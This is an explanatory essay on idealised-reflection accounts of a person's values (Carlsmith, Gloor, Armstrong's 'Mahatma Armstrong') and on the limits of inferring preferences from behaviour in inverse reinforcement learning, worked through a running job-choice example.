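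The restriction is hard to state because an ideally informed person might be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world in which light bounces between tiny mirrored machines, computing something that no human concept describes. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of puppies playing in the grass instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the procedure that produced galaxy Joe. But he would also agree with a brainwasher after being brainwashed, so his future agreement can't show that the procedure is a good one.

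### The novel that makes egoists

A more ordinary case has the same structure. Suppose a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do this to her. The book contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. She now thinks reading it would amount to brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it showed her a more compelling way to live. She can already predict the effect, so a better forecast won't settle whether her ideal reflection includes reading the book.

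Under one test, which Carlsmith discusses and credits to conversation with Carl Shulman, an influence is suspect if it would work whatever its content. An orator who could persuade you of anything fails, but the novel may pass, since it may work only because of what it says about selfishness. The test also casts doubt on attachments that most people consider legitimate, such as a person's love for her home town, since she would have loved a different town if she had grown up there.

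In Carlsmith's other example, an experience changes people's values without any argument. People who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to think that time in it is the highest good, because the machine gives their brains a very strong reward. Travel, good food and romance work on the brain in the same way, but less strongly. A person who enters the machine might become addicted, or she might discover how good the experience is relative to her.

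We could study whether the novel's effect fades after a week, or disappears when readers discuss the book with a hostile critic. That would be useful to know, but if we count a change as sound because it survives both, we have already chosen a procedure. Carlsmith considers three possible sources for this choice: a standard independent of the person's attitudes, the attitudes she has now, and the attitudes she would have after idealisation.

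### A procedure that ignores the person's attitudes

Full information is the strongest candidate for a procedure that suits everyone. One reason to require it is that it corrects factual mistakes like the one about the petrol.

Most of the cases Carlsmith uses to show the appeal of idealisation are harder, because more information may not resolve the conflict. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she pays each time she swaps one holiday for the next. If she notices this and wants to stop, she can reverse any one of the three preferences, but each reversal gives her a consistent ranking with a different favourite city. She could know everything about the three cities and still not know which preference to reverse. Harriet wants a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't want this. She may keep both the spite and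 the wish however much she learns about the colleague.

Carlsmith has more sympathy with another reason for requiring full information. Once a person knows everything, she has no facts left to learn, so she no longer has a reason to put off deciding. But if she can't learn what to want for its own sake from incomplete knowledge, she can't learn it from complete knowledge either. He is also suspicious of the leap from a person to an all-knowing mind. Few owners would decide whether to put down an old dog by asking what the dog would want if it became a kind of god, and someone who trusts the same leap for humans should explain the difference.

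Philosophers often require more than information, such as empathy, a vivid imagination or a calm mood, and each addition needs a defence. Carlsmith asks why reflection in a calm mood should have more authority than reflection in a heated one, and what could count as a bias about values if there is no independent truth about them. Reflective equilibrium raises similar questions, because someone has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a persistent intuition. Carlsmith considers a suggestion, from discussion with Nick Beckstead, that we use whichever standards work in fields that do have right answers. If simple theories tend to be true in physics, we would prefer simple theories in ethics. But physicists have reason to prefer simplicity because it leads to the truth, and that reason doesn't carry over to ethics if there is no independent truth to find.

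This objection is stronger against some requirements than others. Sobel's ice cream test gives a good reason to want accurate knowledge of each option, but it doesn't settle whether the altruist should read the novel. Requiring ideal reflection to include every truthful book favours openness, while excluding books that destroy sympathy favours altruism. Adopting either rule for everybody means making a value judgement on their behalf.

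### A procedure chosen by present attitudes

We could instead let Ana choose which kind of reflection counts. If she trusts long walks and her sister's advice, her ideal reflection would consist of those. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition works partly like this, since it refers to what people would want if they were more the people they wished to be.

But Ana may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about the jobs. Carlsmith compares this with telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on one using the best system. A defender could answer that Ana already follows some method, even if she can't describe it, and the investigator only has to work out where it leads. Carlsmith accepts that a person would do something definite in any fully described situation. But suppose Bob would set up his reflection one way on a rainy morning and another way after a good breakfast.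 Deciding that one of these choices carries out Bob's plan and the other is noise takes a good deal of interpretation.

Even if Ana had definite views on method, it isn't obvious why they should overrule her other views. Harriet's spite and her wish to be rid of it are both her desires, and the wish shouldn't take priority just because it is a desire about a desire. Idealisers usually suppose that the wish would prevail and the spite would go. Giving priority to a preference for consistency also needs a justification, since it might remove several things Ana cares about to make the rest fit together. Carlsmith thinks more can be said for consistency but doesn't attempt to make that case.

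His other objection is that Ana can't be wrong about the procedure under this approach. Suppose she endorses a method and then learns that it would make her indifferent to her sister. She might reasonably reject the method, but if her present endorsement is final, she has to accept the indifference. Some people would also choose methods that fix their beliefs early and leave them permanently ignorant, which seems like a mistake.

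Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, raised a related worry in a 2025 comment on *Reminder*, a short post about how little agreement there is in ethics. He asks what the real values are of someone whose apparent values can change drastically through ordinary contact with other people, and who has no interest in careful philosophical inquiry. He thinks much work on making AI systems serve people's values assumes that users want to reflect. An AI system could simply give unreflective people more power, but Dai argues that they might then reshape the world according to essentially random values. When people don't want to reflect, we can hardly use their present attitudes to choose a good method of reflection for them.

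### A procedure chosen by idealised attitudes

Whether such people would still choose those methods if they were more idealised depends on how they should be idealised. It is circular to answer that they should be idealised in the way they would choose after being idealised.

We could try to avoid the circle by accepting only procedures that Ana would recommend after going through them. But several procedures could meet this requirement, or none. Suppose a month in a monastery would leave her with a weight of 0.8 on free time and the conviction that people find out what matters to them in silence. A month on a trading floor would leave her with a weight of 0.2 and the conviction that people find out under pressure. Both procedures meet the requirement, but she would take job A after one and job B after the other. If each month instead left her wishing she had spent it in the other place,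 neither procedure would meet the requirement.

Carlsmith thinks self-endorsement is far too easy to achieve. Someone who could brainwash you into maximising paperclips could probably also make you regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Readers of the egoist novel would recommend it, and altruists who avoided it would recommend avoiding it.

Adding checks doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose Ana's values are defined as whatever ten copies of her would conclude after a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years checking that they endorse each step. Carlsmith asks why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checking. These questions matter because the procedure is supposed to define what is valuable relative to Ana, and the shorter version can't be the definition if a longer one might correct its mistakes. They matter much less if Ana treats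 the copies' conclusion only as evidence, as Muehlhauser and Williamson treat the ideal self's preferences.

A reader who replied to Carlsmith's essay proposed moving in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. People would start by imagining a version of themselves in an obviously better position, without the threat of extinction or some kinds of destructive conflict, and let that version decide how to continue. The reader offered this as a useful heuristic and agreed that it couldn't define what is good. Even the simple early steps involve value judgements, and they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires, much as early reforms can change which groups hold power in a country. Carlsmith thought it reasonable to defer to such a process.

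### Approving one step at a time

*Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong 2013) tells a story in which small steps go badly wrong. The first Armstrong wants to be more altruistic. His successors extend their altruism equally to all sentient creatures, and then to all living things, because sentience has no clear boundary. Life has no clear boundary either, so the next step is to value all worthwhile things. The seventh Armstrong values objects as well as living beings and hates to see them destroyed, but is ready to start destroying things himself.

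Each version of Armstrong has a reason to become the next, but the first would never have agreed to become the seventh. For example, suppose Ana will accept becoming a wiser version of herself as long as that version's weight on free time is within 0.1 of her current weight. If she starts at 0.3, she can reach 0.8 in five steps, and she approves each step when she takes it. But the Ana at 0.3 would reject the Ana at 0.8, and the two would choose different jobs.

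Readers of the story disagreed about where it went wrong. One blamed the first step, because "more altruism" is too vague a goal to preserve what Armstrong cares about. Another blamed the last step, because the earlier ones at least had reasons behind them. Yudkowsky imagined giving the story to a young AI as an example of how extrapolation shouldn't work, and the AI asking which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. In another reader's continuation, the human isn't clever enough to answer and asks to be made a little smarter, and the AI asks for a general rule about which improvements are safe.

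The first Armstrong could have a veto over the whole path. But the reader who suggested something like this pointed out that the same veto would let a committed racist remain one forever. As a compromise, he proposed allowing only two or three steps between a person and their extrapolated self, with the option to change that number later. Any such limit would prevent some growth as well as some corruption.

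Lukas Gloor, who later wrote a series of essays on moral anti-realism, was less willing to give the first Armstrong a say. He pictured an eighteenth-century man who refuses to grant rights to black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. The man is right about where the argument leads but wrong to treat this as an objection. Gloor thought the first Armstrong shouldn't vote on the conclusion until he has gone through all the arguments. He agreed that the path in the story was absurd, but he judged it by the reasoning at each step. That reasoning is poor, because a fuzzy boundary between living and non-living things doesn't make the difference between them unimportant, and smarter successors would probably notice the mistake. Armstrong's story therefore gives little reason to expect careful reflection to end so badly, but it shows that approval at every step can't rule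 this out.

### Convergence and tolerance

The choice between procedures might not matter. Ana may reach much the same conclusion whichever books she reads, in whatever order, and whether or not it rains. If a hundred defensible procedures all leave her with a weight between 0.6 and 0.65, she should take job A, and nobody needs to decide which procedure has authority. Carlsmith treats this as an empirical possibility that researchers can explore with simplified computer models. In a reply to a reader, he guesses that individual deliberation is fairly sensitive to where it starts.

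Convergence can also come from the procedure. In the comments on his story, Armstrong suggests looking at how many final positions a process allows. If very few are possible, the process determines the outcome more than the person's initial values do. One reader replied that this might instead be a sign of objective morality, and another that a good process could easily have far fewer satisfactory end points than starting points. Both replies are fair, but a hypnotist who left every client with a weight of 0.7 would also produce perfect convergence. Ana should be more impressed if many different procedures lead her to the same weight than if one procedure leads many different people to it.

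If different ways of reflecting don't converge, we might accept some vagueness about which ones count. Carlsmith observes that some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs that takes. Similarly, there can be good and bad ways to reflect without a sharp line between them, and a blow to the head is clearly a bad one. This helps Ana if the acceptable procedures leave her between 0.6 and 0.8, but if they leave her between 0.4 and 0.7, the vagueness leaves her choice of job unsettled, as it does the choice between altruism and egoism for the woman with the novel.

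Partial agreement among her possible idealised selves may still guide her. Carlsmith expects that hardly any of his own would devote themselves to eating bricks or producing helium, so it would be a mistake for him to devote himself to either. He might also reasonably prefer the world that any of those selves would create to the one he would create without further reflection. Theorists have built decision rules on this kind of agreement, but someone still has to decide which selves count. It is easy to exclude a self who was brainwashed into eating bricks, but hard to decide whether to include the novel's readers.

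Carlsmith ends by giving up the search for a procedure with built-in authority. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self, even if every procedure leads to it. He treats idealised selves as possible advisers and thinks people decide how far to defer to each, partly creating their values as they do so. He compares this position to existentialism and admits he hasn't fully explained how such a choice can avoid being arbitrary.

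If he is right, an investigator can discover what each of Ana's advisers would recommend but not which one she must follow. Ana can settle that herself, but a relative deciding for an unconscious patient may have to choose between the patient's possible selves as well as predict what they would want.

### Pitfalls and judgement calls

*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes what a person would have to decide before reflecting. Gloor divides a reflection procedure into an environment, which determines what the person can do, and a strategy for using it. His favourite environment is a comfortable retreat, such as a mansion by a lake, with a very capable AI adviser. People there can run simulated copies of themselves to find out, for example, what they would value if they had read the same philosophers in a different order.

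Such a place has pitfalls, which a careful person could avoid at least in theory:

- A visitor who wants to learn about pleasure might lose centuries in simulations of it.
- Outsiders might tamper with the reflection to change its result.
- A visitor overwhelmed by the options might fix her values on impulse just to be finished.
- Some arguments might succeed by exploiting quirks of the human mind, as a sweet could be so delicious that people would sell out everything else they valued for another.

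The visitor also has to make judgement calls, however careful she is. If she reflects alone, loneliness may affect her, and if she brings friends, she may come to share their values out of sympathy. Without competition for status, she might think more honestly, or she might adopt values that nobody could live by in ordinary life. The outside world is paused while she thinks, so nothing is urgent, and someone who would devote her life to fighting poverty because people are suffering now might form quite different aims in the mansion. She also has to decide whether to increase her intelligence, and then whether to trust the person she becomes.

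The distinction is useful, but it doesn't sort every case. Gloor's pitfalls include a story like Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* that most people find highly persuasive. Carlsmith's egoist novel is very similar, but Carlsmith treats it as an open question. The altruist therefore has to make a judgement call about whether the novel is a pitfall.

Ana can't avoid deciding whether her reflection should include friends, rivals or a bigger brain. Gloor concludes that if she is competent to decide this, she may be equally competent to decide now how much free time matters, since she has much more experience of working hours than of simulated copies of herself. He thinks people can reasonably differ in how much they defer to future reflection, though he advises almost everyone against deferring completely or not at all. He also accepts that a person's values may be indeterminate, or "under-defined"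 in his term. He doesn't see this as a defect in itself, but he does see a problem when people leave their values open by accident and would have reflected differently had they realized this could happen.

### Whether to bet on convergence

Some people accept that reflection may not converge but think they should act as if it will. They reason that if all careful thinkers would eventually agree on one morality, a great deal depends on finding it, and if they wouldn't, what anyone does matters much less. Even a small chance of agreement would then be a reason to keep an open mind.

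Gloor argues that this bet makes sense only for people without firm convictions. He compares moral views to mountains seen through fog. Someone drawn to none of them loses nothing by waiting for the fog to clear, but someone already committed to one may lose it if she returns to open-minded reflection. That loss would matter to her as much as missing the one true mountain, because she cares about the same concrete things, such as helping people, whether or not everyone else would come to agree. Likewise, a marathon runner can keep training for marathons after learning that sprinters have a different ideal of fitness.

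Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of convergence, and that open-minded reflection would gain a person 10 units of whatever she cares about if convergence occurs. Someone with no convictions loses nothing by reflecting if there is no convergence, so the expected value of reflection for her is 0.1 × 10 = 1. For someone who would lose a conviction worth 4 units in that case, it is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.6. The bet seemed to apply to everyone only because it left out this loss. The calculation depends on Gloor's claim that both outcomes can be valued on a common scale, which anyone who thinks that only a universally shared morality matters will reject. Gloor also allows that some uncertainty always remains, so a convinced person still has some reason to keep thinking.

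Dai and Gloor argued about this in the 2025 discussion under *Reminder*. Dai asked why anyone should fix basic assumptions now, when people may later be able to learn what they would conclude after a hundred years of thought from each possible set. Dai argued that humans have explored only a tiny fraction of the possible arguments, and that nobody today would advise the people of a thousand years ago to fix their assumptions. Gloor replied that reasoning never finishes unless some assumptions are fixed, and that a far more intelligent version of Dai might see many more considerations and still not know how to choose between them. Gloor also saw a drawback to waiting, saying that he would have been less motivated and had fewer useful ideas if he hadn't been convinced that reducing suffering was what mattered to him.

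Neither persuaded the other, and each has the stronger case on a different kind of question. Dai's advice suits decisions that can wait and that new arguments might change. Ana has to answer two employers this month, and a better forecast might not help her. The altruist had an accurate forecast of how the novel would affect her and still didn't know whether to read it. The tools Dai hopes for could still reveal some pitfalls, and might show that nearly every procedure Ana would consider leads her to the same job.

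## What choices can and cannot reveal about a utility function

Every kind of reflection Ana might choose starts from the weight w she gives free time now, so an investigator has to estimate w first. Suppose he studies her past choices and concludes that w is 0.48, give or take 0.05. Job B is better for her at 0.48, but w could be as high as 0.53, which would make job A better. In that case, recommending B would lose her 8 × 0.53 − 4 = 0.24 units of value.

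If the errors are random, more data would settle it. With 25 times as many observations, the margin would fall to 0.01, and if the estimate stayed at 0.48, every weight in the range would favour B. The investigator can also ask better questions. Asking Ana whether she would give up $50,000 a year for three more free hours a week is nearly useless, because anyone with a weight below about 0.91 will refuse. Asking whether she would give up $5,000 directly tests whether w is above 0.5. According to *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, well-chosen comparisons could cut the cost of collecting answers by 80%.

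Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an investigator who simply counts how often a person takes each action in each situation. If every situation keeps recurring, these frequencies converge on the true probability of each action in each situation. Even with unlimited data of this kind, the investigator might still not know what the person wants.

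### Goals and planners

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer goals from behaviour. Researchers represent a person's goals by a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation and serves as a utility function, and her behaviour by a policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation. Most methods assume that she does what is best for her goals, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic ones, such as underestimating how long a task will take.

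Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) allows for these mistakes by adding a planner, the rule that turns a person's goals into behaviour. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then p(R) = π. The investigator observes π and wants to find R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume, in his favour, that he already knows π perfectly, so he would learn nothing more by watching the person for longer.

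An observer can't determine a person's reward function R from their policy π alone, because for any π and any R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

Suppose Ana accepts overtime whenever her employer offers it. An investigator could explain this in several ways:

- She wants income and plans well.
- She wants to earn as little as possible and plans perversely, always doing what is worst for her goals.
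- She wants nothing and accepts from habit.

Watching her in a hundred other firms wouldn't help, because a suitable planner can match whatever she does there too.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations of this artificial kind, which they call degenerate, for any policy at all. They use two special planners. The indifferent planner, p_π, outputs π whatever the goals are. The greedy planner, p_g, takes the action with the highest immediate reward. They also define a reward function R_π that gives 1 to the action π prescribes in each situation and 0 to every other action. Finally, −p is the planner that treats R as p would treat −R. The three pairs are:

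- (p_π, 0): the person has no goals and follows π anyway.
- (p_g, R_π): the person wants only to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- (−p_g, −R_π): the person wants to do anything except what she does, and always fails.

The last pair fits because the two minus signs cancel, so −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π. We can turn any sensible explanation into its opposite in the same way. If Ana has goals R and a mostly competent planner p, the pair (−p, −R) predicts her behaviour just as well.

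Someone acting on Ana's behalf could therefore do a great deal of harm. The regret of a policy is the best total reward that anyone could expect to achieve under the true R, minus the total that the policy achieves. Whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst regret possible:

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

The helper's regret under R and his regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst totals possible under R, because his policy's total under −R is the negative of its total under R and the two cancel. At least one of the regrets must therefore be half that gap or more. Suppose he has to accept or refuse a single shift for Ana, and one option is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but he doesn't know which. If he chooses wrongly, his regret is 2. Tossing a coin limits his expected regret to 1 whichever option she prefers,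 and no other method guarantees less.

This bound comes from 2017 work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. Armstrong and Mindermann applied it to preferences in a paper published at NIPS 2018. A reviewer for the conference thought that applying the bound this way had not taken much work, and advised them to emphasise their argument about simplicity instead.

### Preferring simple explanations

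Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule fails to exclude the idea that Ana always defeats her own purposes, even though that idea looks contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If a planner and a reward function fit Ana's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function produces her policy. That takes very little extra code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Building the three degenerate pairs from the policy takes only a few symbols, so they are close to the simplest explanations available.

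Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex, because it has to specify a person's biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people's preferences has to include how strong the effect is for each person and product. It also has to separate biases from tastes, and people disagree about which are which. In a 1974 study of Allais's gambles, for instance, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their answers after hearing an argument.

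The claim that a reasonable account of Ana is more complicated than its rivals is the weakest part of the case, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. Her behaviour comes from a brain with billions of neurons, so every description of it will be long, and the shortest might be one that describes her real goals and mistakes. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since anyone building them would need that description to produce the policy. A similar argument could be made against simplicity in physics. One could replace the laws of nature with a single law that whatever happens, happens, and build that law from the full history of the world, but few people would conclude from this that simplicity is no guide in physics.

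This objection does not rule out the pair (−p, −R). Even if the reasonable account is the simplest, its opposite is almost as short, since an instruction to choose the smallest number is hardly longer than one to choose the largest. But a small difference in length can still matter, because under the usual simplicity rule each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann show only that the two lengths differ by no more than some constant, and they leave the size of that constant to intuition. The NIPS reviewer objected that the corresponding constant in the submitted draft could be large, but expected the central claim to hold.

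Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Under some technical assumptions, the degenerate pairs are still among the simplest when we count a program's running time as well as its length. Judging only the goals or only the planner doesn't work either, because the pair (p_π, 0) has the simplest possible goals and the other two have very simple planners.

Rival explanations that fit the evidence perfectly also cause more trouble for preferences than for physics. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could change the odds between this theory and Einstein's, but an engineer can use either one. Observations also can't change the odds between two accounts of Ana that predict the same behaviour. Yet a helper who believes one account might find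 her more overtime, while a helper who believes the other would try to keep her away from it.

A reader commenting on that post imagines someone who drinks coffee and doesn't take heroin. One possible account is that he wants to give up coffee but can't wake without it, so drinking it is a mistake. Another is that avoiding heroin is the mistake, since he would behave as if he wanted it once he had tried it. Each account fits everything he does, given a suitable theory of his errors. An idealisation procedure that removes mistakes would take him off coffee under the first account and put him on heroin under the second.

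### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Hardly anyone would take the heroin account seriously, because people already make assumptions about what others want. The theorem makes no such assumptions and allows the planner to be any function, including functions that no human brain resembles. The results about simplicity also depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the reasonable account of Ana is the single symbol 0 and every other account is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as picking the largest number, have short programs. Defining a reasonable language in general remains an open problem.

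Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that people's preferences are unknowable. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them would let an investigator infer the rest from data. For example, the assumption that Ana usually does better than chance at getting what she wants rules out the perverse planner.

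What people say about their preferences is also behaviour. If Ana says she wishes she worked less, a planner could have produced those words from politeness or habit, even if she loves overtime. Her remark is evidence against her loving overtime only if the investigator assumes that she is usually sincere and knows her own mind. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) compares the problem to interpreting a dishonest politician, whose words are real data but poor evidence of what he thinks.

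In a comment on that post, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. People discount the future more heavily in their actions than in what they say they prefer. If the same preferences lie behind both, the difference must come from bias. He accepts that the investigator would still need some examples of what counts as a bias. Ana might approve of short hours and accept the overtime anyway, and the comparison alone wouldn't show whether her actions or her opinions were mistaken.

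Examining how a person reaches a decision could help more than observing the choice alone. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice will lose only if Bob holds both remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting as if he does. Alice calls, which makes sense whether she wants to win his money or flatter him by losing. Suppose we can read the program she runs. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when that chance is below a half, she wants to flatter him.

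The method works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. The parts of a brain aren't labelled, so even with a complete wiring diagram, someone would have to work out which activity amounts to a belief, a desire or a mistake. They would have much less freedom in assigning these labels than the theorem allows, since each part would at least have to do something like the job its label describes. Brain data could therefore rule out many planners without settling every disputed case.

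Human judgement could supply the labels that separate preferences from biases. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, programmers give an algorithm a few examples of each, and it learns the categories well enough to understand the whole psychology literature. In his pessimistic scenario, the categories are too tangled for examples to separate. He argues that the effect of an irrelevant number on what people will pay is formally very similar to a taste, and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. Moral feelings about purity also use part of the emotion of disgust. In that case, an algorithm might sort the training examples correctly but make large errors elsewhere, however intelligent it was.

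Shared assumptions would make investigators agree, but could also lead them all to the same mistake. It is hard to doubt that people want something and get it more often than they would by chance. But an assumption about how much overtime a sensible person accepts is much closer to a view about how Ana ought to live, and an investigator who makes it has partly decided the answer before looking at her choices.

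### What a known model of choice reveals

Most researchers avoid the general problem by assuming a particular planner, most commonly Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often but not always. For Ana, the odds of choosing job A over job B are e^(β(8w − 4)) to 1, where β measures how consistently she follows her preferences.

Suppose she picks jobs like A over jobs like B 69% of the time. Then β(8w − 4) = 0.8, which many combinations of β and w satisfy. We can distinguish between these combinations by offering her a job D with 9 units of free time and 4 of income. It is worth 4 + 5w to her, so the odds that she picks it over B are e^(β(9w − 4)) to 1.

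| β | w | Chooses A over B | Chooses D over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 69% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 69% | 87% |
| −1 | 0.4 | 69% | 60% |

In the last row, Ana tends to choose what she likes less. If she picks D 80% of the time, only the first row fits. But the investigator reached that result by assuming that Ana values both free time and income, that their values add together, and that she is equally consistent in both choices.

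Decisions with later consequences are harder, because an action may be attractive in itself or for what it leads to. Cao and colleagues study people who choose in a similar, partly random way, and describe exactly which reward functions fit a given policy:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

Here f(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and the policy π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes that action. λ measures how random her choices are, and γ how much she values the next period relative to this one. T gives the chance of moving to each new situation s′, and the sum runs over all of them. v is the value of being in a situation. An investigator can pick any v and calculate a reward function that fits the policy perfectly. With 12 situations and two actions in each, the investigator must find 24 rewards, but the policy supplies only 12 independent numbers.

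Suppose overtime is worth x to Ana now and also improves her prospects next year by y. If her discount factor γ is 0.5, accepting is worth x + 0.5y. If we know only that this total is 5, we can't tell whether she values just the extra pay now (x = 5, y = 0) or mostly wants the promotion (x = 1, y = 8). But if she moves to a firm where overtime has no effect on promotion, it will be worth 5 to her in the first case and 1 in the second. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that seeing people with the same reward function choose in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates, is normally enough to find every reward up to a constant, provided the rest of the model is known and correct.

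The proviso about discount rates matters because, when the rates are unknown, a unique answer is not necessarily correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a small simulated problem with two experts whose discount rates the investigator didn't know. For every pair of rates tried, exactly one reward function, up to a constant, reproduced both experts' behaviour, but about 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. In problems the researchers designed with enough experts, only the true rates fitted.

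Beliefs add a further unknown. Ana might accept overtime because she badly wants a promotion, or because she overestimates how much overtime will help her get one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices don't determine rewards, beliefs and discount rates together without further restrictions. Sometimes the researcher already knows one of them. If a player serving in a game cares only about winning it, the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the player's choices can help reveal their beliefs. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that a better estimation method won't remove the ambiguity, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same data.

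Researchers have recently studied more realistic planners, and the answers are still often incomplete:

- Some people don't find out everything about their options because paying attention is costly. For them, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives a test that yields a set of possible utilities and attention costs. If Ana skips the small print, she may not care what it contains, or she may find contracts exhausting.
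- Other people are still learning what works for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers learners whose average losses, compared with the best strategy, shrink towards zero. In general, an observer can infer only which action they prefer in each situation. If Ana tries several jobs and settles in B, we learn that B is her favourite but not by how much.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that how much this ambiguity matters depends on what the investigator wants to do with the result. If Boltzmann rationality is the right model, every reward function that fits a person's behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order within the environment where that behaviour was observed. The investigator can then advise Ana about overtime at her present firm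 without knowing whether she wants the pay or the promotion. Extrapolation is more demanding, because it concerns what she would want in circumstances where she may never have made a choice.

### When the model of mistakes is wrong

All these guarantees depend on having the right planner. Suppose Ana's true weight on free time, w, is 0.7, but she thinks job B will leave her 7 units of free time when it will really leave her 4. She therefore values B at 7w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − w, or 7.3, and A at 4 + 4w, or 6.8, so she takes B. An investigator who assumes that she judged both jobs correctly will conclude that her weight is below 0.5.

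A smaller mistake would do less harm here. If Ana overestimated B's free time by only 0.2 units, she would switch to A at a weight of about 0.51 instead of 0.5. But her problem has only one unknown number. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) asks how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before an investigator draws false conclusions about a person's goals. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the errors and finds that a very slightly wrong model can lead to a very wrong reward function. Its measure treats two reward functions as identical if they rank all policies in the same order, so a large error isn't merely a difference in units. The result doesn't show how often such errors occur with real people.

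Simulations suggest that misjudging how someone is irrational can easily distort what we infer about their preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various kinds of irrationality and tested how well their rewards could be inferred. When the kind was known, irrationality sometimes made inference harder and sometimes easier. Assuming that everyone was Boltzmann-rational harmed inference far more than these differences did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to the reward at the bottom of a grid because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see the one at the top. An observer who assumes that she saw both concludes that the bottom reward can't be much less valuable to her than the top one.

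Better models should reduce such errors, but Skalse and Abate think it will never be realistic to remove every inaccuracy (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). One way to improve a model is to learn it from people whose rewards are already known, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does. For example, an experimenter could pay volunteers for points in a game and study how they fall short of the best score. This gives evidence about human mistakes, but the experimenter has to assume that the volunteers want the points and that they make similar mistakes when choosing a career.

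In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested in human studies whether researchers can influence how people express their preferences so that their answers better fit the assumed model. This could make estimates of Ana's weight w more reliable if it changed only how she reported it. If her answers became more orderly, an investigator would still need some way to check that he hadn't changed the weight itself.

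### Whether there is a fact to find

The fact that choices underdetermine people's preferences doesn't show that those preferences are indeterminate. In the poker hand, Alice runs either the program that seeks money or the one that seeks Bob's affection. Her call doesn't reveal which, but anyone who can read and understand the program could tell.

The theorem doesn't show that people have definite preferences either. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a person has a reward function and a planner, and ask whether an observer could find them. A real brain may not divide neatly into these two parts. Armstrong notes that we can describe someone who eats when hungry as having a preference for food that comes and goes, or as having a constant preference for eating when hungry. It is hard to see what discovery about her brain would make one description right and the other wrong. The choice is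 harmless here, because anyone who wants to help her will feed her at the same times under either description.

Anyone who hopes to extrapolate preferences has to treat some behaviour as error, and so needs assumptions about which behaviour that is. One could avoid the problem by defining a preference as nothing more than a pattern of choice. On this view, Ana wants overtime because she takes it, and there is no hidden planner to discover. But the man who drinks the petrol would then want petrol, and Ana could never choose against her preferences, so an idealisation procedure would have no mistakes to correct.

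Those assumptions matter most when an influence changes the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider someone whose behaviour changes after another agent interferes with her. An observer can say that she is still rational but has new goals, or that she has the same goals but the interference has stopped her from pursuing them. Both accounts fit everything she does before and after. The same two accounts fit the altruist who reads the novel that turns people into egoists, and observing her selfish behaviour for the rest of her life won't show which is right.

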